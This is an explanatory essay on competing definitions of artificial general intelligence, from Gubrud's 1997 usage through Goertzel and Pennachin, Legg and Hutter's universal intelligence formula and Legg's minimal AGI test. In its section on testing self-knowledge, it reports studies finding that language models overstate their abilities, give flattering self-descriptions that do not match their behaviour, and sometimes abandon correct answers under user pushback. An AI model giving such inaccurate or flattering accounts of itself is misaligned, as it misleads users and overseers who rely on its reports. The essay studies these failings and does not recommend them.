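# What counts as artificial general intelligence: competing definitions and what they leave open

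## Where does the term AGI come from, and why did it arrive without a fixed definition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad rather than specialised ability. Researchers disagree about how broad and how advanced that ability must be, and whose abilities it should be compared with. The phrase first appeared in a 1997 paper on military technology, which AI researchers seem to have missed. A few of them came up with the phrase again in the early 2000s as a book title, and it then spread to the large AI companies, which now treat AGI as a goal. In September 2026, one of these companies, OpenAI, said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to, with its new model Astra. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that machines had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions, but still lack essential faculties by others.

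### A word for an arms race

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was worried about war when he wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for a talk. Its main subject is the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Gubrud argued that rival states with assemblers could multiply their arsenals within days, and that starting second would be too dangerous for either side.

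Gubrud presents advanced AI as another route to the same danger. He argues that people limit industrial production and military operations because they get tired, make mistakes, and resist being herded into senseless wars. A state that replaced them with machines would have a war economy that ran itself and went into action without delay. To make this argument, Gubrud needed a term for a machine that could replace a human brain in any of this work.

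Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that at least equals the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and they need only be competent enough for their application. He also doubted that AI would stay at human level for long. Even a machine that only matched human intelligence would have an advantage, since it would never tire and its owners could copy it without schooling each copy for twenty years.

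### A title for a book

Most AI researchers had stopped trying to build general machines before the term AGI caught on. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) write in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that put the term into circulation, that general intelligence was the field's original focus, but all but a few researchers had dropped it because the problem proved so hard. They add that work on it had acquired a reputation rather like that of research on perpetual motion. Ben Goertzel told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase".

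Most researchers built narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played draughts. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the new term as a reaction to such projects by people who felt that their colleagues had lost sight of the larger goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She points out that some of the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the whole field advance.

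AI programs had been called general before without being so. The General Problem Solver, an early example, broke a goal into ever smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. Goertzel and Pennachin argue that these are not really general problems, because the program learned nothing in solving them.

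Generality is also separate from level of ability. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet Musser counts them as general. Not everyone would agree. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less text than today's models need.

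Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were collecting papers by the scattered researchers who still wanted to build general machines, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he later told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in an interview, narrow AI is real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, including Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls reasoning that if generality was the point, the name should include the word "general".

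Goertzel admits in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he did not love the phrase but had received no better suggestion. He dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates it to 2001. In both accounts, Legg came up with the name without knowing of Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel heard about only some years later.

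The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, chose "artificial general intelligence" over two names already in use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same idea, but its opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought a silly name for a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The other name, "human-level intelligence", was used at academic workshops. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected it because people are good at some things and poor at others, so "human level" is not a clear standard, especially for machines that work nothing like a brain. Their choice of "general" left out the comparison with humans that most later definitions would adopt.

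### From a field to a kind of machine

The editors knowingly left the term loose. They write in the preface that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term", but insist that it has a clear qualitative meaning. They describe it, "loosely speaking", in terms of self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve new problems. Their contributors did not agree on a definition either. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that shares its title with the book, recalls that around forty researchers at a 2006 workshop had no common view of what AGI was or how to get there, but agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole.

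A loose definition is enough for a research field. Biologists study life while disagreeing about what it is, and a researcher deciding which workshop to attend doesn't need a test for whether a system counts as AGI. A strict definition in 2007 would probably have excluded some of the book's contributors.

Legg recalls that people took up the term online and very quickly began asking when AGI would arrive, a question that makes sense for a machine but not for a field of study. AGI had changed from the name of a field into the name of "a category of artifacts", and "then it needs a definition". Nobody had supplied one that could settle such a question. Legg says "perhaps it was a mistake" that he hadn't, though he does not regret the name itself. He thinks "advanced AI" would not have worked because it also covers systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which is advanced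 but can do nothing else.

Others supplied their own definitions. Some people had always pictured AGI as something distant that would transform society, so they defined it by its effects, such as economic growth. Legg thinks of it as the moment when machines can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. When he talks to people about their widely differing forecasts, he often finds that they are using another definition, and in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

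An early definition might not have fixed the term's meaning. Gubrud's paper contained one, but it had no influence on the people who spread the term. Burnell and colleagues quote it at the head of their history of the term but omit the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was. Legg now finds it similar in flavour to his own, but the likeness is only partial. Gubrud cared whether a machine could take over such work, and a machine might do that while lacking many ordinary abilities the work doesn't require.

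### Vague, ambiguous, or both

A word can lack a fixed meaning in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

The word "tall" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases because it fixes no exact boundary. A man of two metres is tall and a man of one metre sixty is not, but any competent speaker of English would hesitate over some heights in between. Measuring a man to the millimetre does not help, because the word sets no cut-off to compare him with.

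"She walked to the bank" is ambiguous because "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A listener who is unsure can ask which one the speaker meant. Each reading of an ambiguous phrase may itself be precise or vague.

Many words of praise also depend on a reference group, the people whose performance sets the standard. The fastest child at a school sports day would come last in an Olympic final with the same time. AI researchers sometimes specify the group. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education. When researchers don't specify the group, as is often the case, a phrase can be both vague and ambiguous.

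If a talent scout describes a man of one metre ninety as "tall for a player", the description is fair if the scout means footballers but wrong if the scout means professional basketball players. This is ambiguity, and asking which sport the scout means resolves it. But even if the answer is football, there is no exact height at which a footballer becomes tall, and the scout could only give one by making it up.

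An operational definition specifies a test and a pass mark that settle whether a term applies. Choosing an arbitrary pass mark is often sensible. "Drunk" is vague, for example, so many countries set a limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, and the police can act on a reading without debating the word. People can accept a reading and still dispute the limit, because some drivers just under it are dangerous and some just over it are not. AGI has no agreed test, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Individual researchers have proposed some. Legg's test runs a machine through a large battery of tasks on which typical human performance is known, then gives a team of people a month or two to find something it cannot do.

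The "general" in AGI has the same double trouble as the scout's report. Wang lists four things that people have taken it to mean:

- The system can solve all problems. Critics like to attack this reading, but Wang knows of no AGI research that has proposed it as an aim.
- The system can solve all the problems that humans can solve. This is the intuitive reading and a widely accepted one.
- The system can solve all computable problems, meaning those that some computer program could solve in principle. Researchers have a full mathematical statement of this idea in AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, but no actual computer can run AIXI.
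- The system can try to solve any problem that someone can represent to it, whether or not it succeeds.

The word "general" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of these readings is meant. The reading about computable problems is exact but out of reach in practice. The reading about problems humans can solve is the most common in public argument, but it is still vague because it doesn't specify which humans must be able to solve a problem or how well.

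### Four choices

Anyone who wants to use a definition of AGI to judge whether an actual machine qualifies has to specify four things, or readers will fill them in differently.

1. Which tasks count. If the standard is "cognitive tasks", somebody has to say what those are. *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay on the history of the term, offers some awkward candidates: doing your taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary, falling in love.
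2. Which people set the standard. A machine can be better than some humans at a task, or than most, or than every one of them, and a typical adult is a much easier rival than a skilled professional.
3. Under which conditions the machine and the people work. A student who may bring the textbook into an examination will usually do better than one who may not. The same goes for a machine with a search engine, more time or several attempts.
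4. How the scores combine. One school fails a pupil who fails any subject, while another looks at the average mark. Under an all-tasks standard, likewise, a single failed task is enough to deny a machine the label. Under an averaged standard, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A machine that beats its human rivals on nine tasks and fails the tenth may therefore be AGI or not, with no disagreement at all about what it did.

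Gubrud's definition settles some of this. It covers tasks in industry and war, and it compares the machine with whoever would otherwise hold the post, such as a mine manager or a staff officer, which is a considerably more demanding standard than the typical adult. It specifies little about conditions beyond speed. The phrase "essentially any phase" of operations comes close to requiring all tasks, but "essentially" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. Goertzel and Pennachin's loose description of 2007 doesn't mention people at all.

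## What did the 2007 definition mean by a reasonable degree of self-understanding?

In the preface to their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin describe AGI as AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". These systems can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new problems that they knew nothing about when they were built. A system might meet some of these conditions and fail others.

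### The conditions one by one

The editors do not define self-understanding in the preface, but their opening chapter gives SOAR as an example of a program without it. SOAR came out of Allen Newell's attempt at a unified theory of cognition. Goertzel and Pennachin write that its builders did not design it for real autonomy or self-understanding, and call it a "disembodied problem-solving tool". In a later chapter, on their own system Novamente, they add that a general intelligence must develop a practical understanding of itself and the world that doesn't depend on any one task or context. A chess program that kept statistics on its own openings would presumably fall short, because its information about itself would apply only to chess.

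"Self-understanding" could still mean several things. A system might know plain facts about itself, such as that it is a computer program. It might know its abilities, and so predict which tasks it will fail. It might know how it tends to behave, for example whether it gives way when someone argues with it. Or it might have some access to its own internal processes as it works. People often have one kind of self-knowledge without another. For example, you may know very well how you act when angry but have no idea how you recognise a face. The term is therefore ambiguous, and each reading is also vague.

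A system with autonomous self-control could take a goal, divide it into steps, notice when a step had failed and change its plan without prompting. A thermostat also controls itself, but only in a limited sense. The preface doesn't specify how long a system must keep doing this or who may set the goal.

The third condition, a variety of complex problems, rules out a chess program. Goertzel and Pennachin try to make it more exact in the Novamente chapter. They call a system fully generally intelligent for complexity N if it can achieve any goal of complexity N in any environment of complexity N. They think people are fully general by this measure only when N is small. For much harder problems, such as making sense of what we see, we rely on specialised parts of the brain that would not help with other problems of the same complexity. This gives the condition a scale, but they don't say what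 value of N an AGI must reach. They also don't say how many contexts make a variety, and what counts as one context is itself disputed.

The last condition is learning. Learning to play a card game invented after the system's release, and playing it well, would be good evidence of this. Playing a new hand of an old card game would not be enough. The editors quote an engineering textbook that counts an automaton as intelligent if it acts correctly on unfamiliar data within the context it was trained on, and they reply that this is not general intelligence. They leave open how unfamiliar the problem must be, how much teaching the system may have, and whether it must still remember the game the next day. These gaps matter more for today's language models because their training data already includes the rules of many games.

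### Why "reasonable degree" is harder to apply than "tall"

Self-understanding has no single scale, unlike height, where two people who disagree about where "tall" begins will still agree about which of two men is taller. Suppose one system predicts its failures well but gives a false account of how it adds two numbers, while another does the reverse. Nobody can say which has the higher degree of self-understanding without first deciding which kind matters more.

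"Tall" also usually implies a comparison group. "Reasonable" more often depends on a purpose. A kitchen scale that is two grams off is reasonably accurate for weighing flour but not for weighing medicine. The preface gives neither a group nor a purpose, so readers have to supply one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of small programming jobs. A model that accepted a job gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them, so to do well it had to judge which ones it could do.

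Imagine an agent that receives 100 such offers, 50 of them within its powers. It accepts 70 jobs, of which it can do 45 and can't do 25, so it earns $20. A perfect judge of its own abilities would earn $50, and an agent that accepted everything would earn nothing. Does this agent have a reasonable degree of self-understanding? Here are three ways to sharpen the phrase, with invented figures for the rivals:

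- Enough for the task. If the owner only wants a profit, the agent passes. But if each failure cost $3, the same choices would lose $30 and it would fail.
- As much as an adult. Suppose human programmers, offered jobs that suited their own abilities in the same way, earned $30 on average. The agent fails, however useful it is to its owner.
- More than current software. Ordinary software in 2007 ran whatever job it received and would have earned nothing, so the agent passes. In a year when rival agents earn $25, it fails.

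The agent makes the same 70 decisions throughout.

### A second definition in the same book

On the first page of their opening chapter, Goertzel and Pennachin give a second, different description of AGI. The program still solves complex problems in various domains and controls itself, but now "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This description no longer mentions self-understanding or learning.

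Some items on this new list are easy to satisfy, since any chess program has strengths and weaknesses. Worries and feelings are much more demanding if they involve subjective experience, and less so if a worry is just an internal signal that a plan is going badly. If both descriptions are read literally, a system that knew its limits exactly but felt nothing could meet the preface's description and fail this one.

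The editors probably did not intend feelings as a strict condition. A few pages later they list what an AGI roughly modelled on human intelligence should have, and the list includes neither feelings nor self-understanding. Such an AGI should be able to solve problems in general, solve problems in some domains especially efficiently, use these general and specialized abilities together, learn from its surroundings and teachers, and get better at new types of problem.

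The same chapter also defines intelligence much more briefly as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", a definition Goertzel had used in earlier work. It is a variant of one in a robotics book, which defined intelligence as behaving appropriately under unpredictable conditions. The editors accept that "appropriate" and "unpredictable" are vague, and that their own version still relies on a subjective judgement of what is complex. In the Novamente chapter they stress that "goals" and "environments" are plural, because neither a single complex goal nor a single narrow environment is enough.

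This definition concerns only what a system achieves, an approach the editors endorse because intelligence is "about what, not how". That seems to conflict with the preface, which puts self-understanding first. The two could be reconciled if, as the editors allow, any sufficiently intelligent system must have certain internal structures and processes, though they think psychology and AI are nowhere near being able to check this. If self-understanding is one of those processes, the preface contains a prediction that highly capable systems will have it. A highly capable system without self-understanding would prove that prediction wrong but would still be intelligent under this definition.

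### Why the editors left it loose

Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that their definition was loose. They wanted it to guide people doing practical work, and it does to some extent, since it makes clear that a better chess program is not the goal. They asked their contributors only to be clear about which concept of intelligence they were using, because the field was still discovering which one suited it best. In the Novamente chapter, they call intelligence an informal concept whose meaning is "complex, ambiguous and multifaceted", and say that a builder needs a working definition but not a complete one.

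The editors also didn't want to define intelligence by comparison with people, so they had rejected the name "human-level intelligence". They similarly doubted that IQ tests would work across AI programs that may differ as much as animal species do, since the tests work fairly well within one culture but much worse across cultures.

This objection is fair, but it removes the comparison group most readers would use. Reading "a reasonable degree" as "about as much as a person has" brings back the standard the editors had just rejected.

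Goertzel later dropped the phrase. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes being able "to broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". They cite the 2007 book for this description but leave out self-understanding, self-control and feelings. They also say that the capability need not extend to every possible environment and that the system's solutions need not be perfectly correct or the best available, two points the preface had left open.

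The editors write that the precise definition of AGI is part of what the field studies. In the same volume, Joscha Bach argues that a model of intelligence must cover emotion, and Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti conclude that general intelligence requires consciousness. So the inner qualities were no longer part of the definition and had become a subject of research.

### Does it matter what happens inside?

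Some researchers thought that such qualities had no place in a definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define a machine's intelligence by how well it performs across all the environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. They consider the definition about complex goals close to their own, but they do not care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside".

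Legg and Hutter defend this position against two well-known thought experiments. In the philosopher Ned Block's, a machine holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. They answer that if a machine can succeed in a huge range of environments, they don't mind whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurd table. In John Searle's Chinese room, a system gives the right answers without understanding any of them. They reply that understanding matters only "to the extent that it affects the measurable performance of the agent". They take the same view of consciousness and emotion, without denying that these exist.

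Their argument also applies to self-understanding. On this view, if self-understanding improves a system's performance in some environment, a complete measure of performance already includes it, and the preface counts it twice. If it makes no difference in any environment, it is unclear what the word refers to, and the preface adds a condition that nobody could check.

The argument depends on the measure being complete, and no real test is complete. Legg and Hutter note that nobody can compute their own measure exactly, and that a real test could only sample some of the environments. They also warn that a machine could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of special tricks and be almost useless at anything else. Nobody could distinguish such a machine from a general one by its test results alone, but examining its inner processes might reveal the difference. So evidence about inner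 processes can be useful even to someone who thinks only performance counts, because it helps predict performance on untried tasks.

### Testing self-knowledge by behaviour

A defender of the 2007 wording can also accept Legg and Hutter's terms. A system that understands itself should show this in its behavior, which can be tested. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran many such tests on language models, and the results differed for different kinds of self-knowledge.

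A model's knowledge of its own abilities is the easiest part of self-understanding to check. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. In a later experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row and saw how each accepted job turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit. Sonnet had become more cautious but no better at judging which jobs it could do.

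The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. In the preface's terms, the models fell short in self-understanding rather than self-control. Longer tasks didn't always help, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through them.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, the newest from 2025, and 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and awareness of the situation. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100 overall, against 66.7 for the engineers and 62.7 for the high-school students, so it just met the standard of "as much as an adult". The median model scored 57.9.

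However, social skill can make up for poor self-knowledge in an overall score. On metacognition alone, the weakest human group beat the median model by 18.1%, and on self-awareness by 50.6%. The self-awareness figure needs some caution because Li and colleagues left out two of the test's four parts, whose questions don't transfer to people, and set the human score at 100% on a third, recognising one's own writing, after a pilot test.

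Models seem to know much less about how they will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models from six companies on nine behavioural evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. Across all nine, the correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

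When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 for other models' predictions about themselves. The models' answers apparently reflected some information about AI assistants but very little about themselves in particular. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. The study detected no improvement in newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

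There is some evidence on the other side. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information about itself that an observer lacked. Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

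A model's awareness of its present inner state is the hardest thing to test, because the researcher needs to know what that state is to check the model's report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, addressed this by inserting a known state. He recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added the difference back in while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one before it had written anything that could have given the answer away, and it described the thought as related to loudness or shouting. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

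Even that rate depends on how the researcher asks. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model detected injected concepts 0.3% of the time. When the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. It is hard to say which figure represents the model's degree of self-understanding.

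It is also unclear what the models are detecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that pushed a model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without altering its internal activity. The four models tested often reported an injection anyway. They may be detecting something unusual without distinguishing whether it comes from the prompt or from internal tampering.

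Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a further reason for doubt. They disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1% of the time, and it beat chance even on an untrained model. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model can find it without any broader understanding of its own workings.

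Singh and colleagues doubt that accurate reports alone could show that a system introspects. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The rule could be a reliable detector, but they would not call it introspection. For them, introspection requires a system to represent its own states as its own, and establishing that takes evidence about how the system works inside. Legg and Hutter would distinguish this rule from real self-monitoring only if the difference affected performance somewhere. The 2007 definition doesn't specify whether such a rule would count as a small degree of self-understanding or none.

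## Why did Legg settle on what people can typically do?

Shane Legg's first definition of machine intelligence, published with Marcus Hutter in 2007, was a formula that gives a score to any agent, whether it is a human, a dog or a chess program. The definition did not mention people, but Legg later decided that it left open a choice he could not make with mathematics alone, and he made that choice by taking human ability as the standard.

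### A score for any agent

The formula expresses mathematically Legg and Hutter's statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They explain the terms with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, the game is the environment and the money is the reward. The best plan is to guess one head every time if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player will eventually notice if they are heavily biased and guess differently. Legg and Hutter think almost any problem or test can take this form.

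An agent's overall score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as the coin game. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
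- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves it, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit one has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

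Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A long polynomial also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but an IQ test would mark 58 wrong.

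Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and the program is useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. Because the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wondered whether people would do much better than some existing learning algorithms.

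### Who decides what is simple?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program for a card game can be shorter in a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards than in one where the programmer has to write the shuffle. K(μ) has the same problem, because it depends on which machine runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine, and their formula works with any of a large class of them.

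The choice can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On the first reference machine the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the card game takes 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On the second machine the weights are the other way round. Agent A is good at mazes and agent B is good at cards:

| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score with the first machine | Score with the second machine |
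|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Agent A's first score, for example, is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475. A counts as more intelligent with the first machine and B with the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that changing the machine can lengthen the shortest programs by only a limited number of bits, because one machine can always run a program that imitates the other. But the weights double or halve with every bit, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight about a thousandfold. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and suggested using only very simple reference machines, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

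Legg and Hutter had been stricter about another free parameter in the same paper. Many researchers multiply future rewards by a discount rate, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Legg and Hutter rejected this because they wanted one definition, not "a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter". They avoided discounting by limiting the total reward in each environment to 1, but they had no similar way to avoid choosing a reference machine.

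Nobody can compute the measure exactly in any case, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment.

### From all environments to ours

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg described how his view had changed. He still thought the formula had clarified what intelligence is, but he called the reference machine "an unresolved part of the whole problem". He argued that if somebody has to choose one, it makes sense to choose one that is meaningful to us, and he thought "human intelligence in a human-like environment" was a natural reference point. In principle, a researcher could keep the formula and pick a reference machine that gives more weight to environments like the ones people live in. But Legg thought it more concrete to look at human intelligence directly and build machines that match it.

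Legg gave several reasons for using humans as the benchmark. We know what human intelligence is because we have it and deal every day with others who have it. We also know that it is possible and powerful enough to have changed the world. A machine that matched it could do the cognitive work people do in the economy. Such a machine would also matter philosophically, since we usually have human intelligence in mind when we think about intelligence.

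These are good reasons to compare machines with people, but they don't show that the standard should be what people can *typically* do. The economic reason might suggest a higher standard, because specialists do much valuable work. Legg could reply that specialists start out as fairly ordinary people who then learn the job. A machine that could learn as well as a typical person might also learn many jobs it could not do at first. In the 2025 podcast, Legg gives learning on the job as an example of something AI systems still did badly.

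The change also had drawbacks. The 2007 formula puts every agent on one scale, so it can compare two weak programs or two superhuman ones, though it sets no threshold for general intelligence. "What people can typically do" sets only a threshold, so a calculator and a nearly human machine both fail. Legg and Hutter had also been proud that their measure was "in no way anthropocentric". Legg gave that up for a standard that people could understand and, he hoped, test.

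### Minimal AGI and full AGI

By December 2025, Legg had divided the idea into levels. In the Google DeepMind podcast, he calls the lowest level minimal AGI and says this is what he means by AGI. To reach it, an AI system must "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do".

Legg argues that if the bar were lower than what people can typically do, a system could pass while failing at things we would expect a person to manage, and we would feel that "we're not really there yet". If the bar were much higher, many people would fail too. Since we believe that people have general intelligence, he thinks a machine that can do what they typically do belongs in the same class.

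The second half of this argument may also count against Legg's own standard. Someone who cannot recognise faces or read a simple graph lacks an ability that people typically have, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Under Legg's standard, a machine with the same single weakness would not be AGI. If a standard is too high when it excludes people who clearly have general intelligence, then requiring every typical ability is too high as well.

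Legg's best answer is probably that he is defining general intelligence in machines, not in people. He describes minimal AGI as the point where an AI no longer fails in ways "we would find surprising if we gave a person that cognitive task". We are used to people with one particular difficulty and usually know what else they can do, but an odd failure in a machine could be a sign of others that nobody has noticed. This is a reason to be stricter with machines, though it has more to do with how far we can trust them than with whether they are general.

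The first half of the argument depends on what surprises us, and that can change. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that people once saw memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, until machines could handle both easily. They expected our concept of intelligence to keep changing with technology. A standard based on what people can actually do is more stable than one based on our expectations, but Legg uses both. Later in the podcast he describes minimal AGI as doing what "we would typically expect people to be able to do". The two standards usually agree, but they differ when we are wrong about what people can do, for example if we assume that most adults can follow written instructions and a survey shows that many can't.

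A machine reaches minimal AGI only when it gains the last of the abilities people typically have, and by then it will probably be far better than any person at many other things. Legg said that the AI systems of 2025 already spoke about 150 languages and knew about the small-town suburb in New Zealand where he grew up. But they had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away, or counting the lines that met at one point of a diagram. He expected developers to fix these weaknesses over several years, while the systems' strengths reached professional level and beyond.

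Legg says that a typical person isn't a Mozart or an Einstein, so a machine could reach minimal AGI and still be unable to invent a new theory in physics or write a great symphony. Matching typical people also wouldn't prove that we understood everything needed for such feats. A system reaches the next level, full AGI, when it can achieve the whole range of what is possible with human cognition. Legg expects this three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's summary of the podcast, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

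The reference group for full AGI is much larger. No single person has had the abilities of both Mozart and Einstein, so full AGI would do something no human has done, even though people have had each of its abilities separately. Legg places artificial superintelligence above full AGI and describes it as far more capable than people can be. He has tried several times to define it precisely, but says every attempt had significant problems.

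Legg calls minimal AGI a historical moment, when AI systems come to belong "in a similar category to us", but says that it "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world". He was less cautious in a 2023 interview, where he said that human-level machines would be economically transformative. The two statements may be compatible if he had a broader range of human ability in mind in 2023, but he did not yet separate minimal from full AGI in that interview.

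### The two-stage test

In 2023 Patel asked Legg what a machine would have to do to reach human level, and suggested finishing the video game Minecraft or getting full marks on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Legg said no single achievement would be enough. In 2025 the podcast's host, Hannah Fry, suggested other tests to him, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning a small sum into a million dollars. Legg pointed out that many people would struggle to make the million, while a trading program might do it but be unable to do anything else.

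Legg's own test is the two-stage one mentioned earlier. To count as AGI, a machine first has to match typical human performance on every task in a collection of perhaps thousands.

A machine that passes goes on to a second stage, because developers can build a system to do any fixed set of tasks without making it general. The searchers then have their month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. They may examine the machine's internal workings and use any method they like. The machine fails if they find one. Otherwise, Legg would say it is AGI for most practical purposes.

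The second stage improves on an ordinary benchmark. A developer can prepare a system for a published exam more easily than for everything a determined team might think of. And because one failure disqualifies a system, a brilliant result in mathematics can't make up for an inability to learn a simple game.

But that rule makes the quality of the first stage very important. Suppose the collection has 5,000 tasks and 99.9% of them are sound. The other five are faulty, perhaps because the official answer is wrong, so a perfect machine would give the right answer and fail. Somebody would have to check every failure before accepting it and decide whether the machine lacked an ability or only made the kind of slip people also make.

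The other weakness is that a search can prove that a gap exists but not that there is none. If a machine fails at one in every thousand things people can typically do, searchers who try 3,000 of them at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails at one in ten thousand, they have only about a 26% chance, and will probably report that the machine has no gaps.

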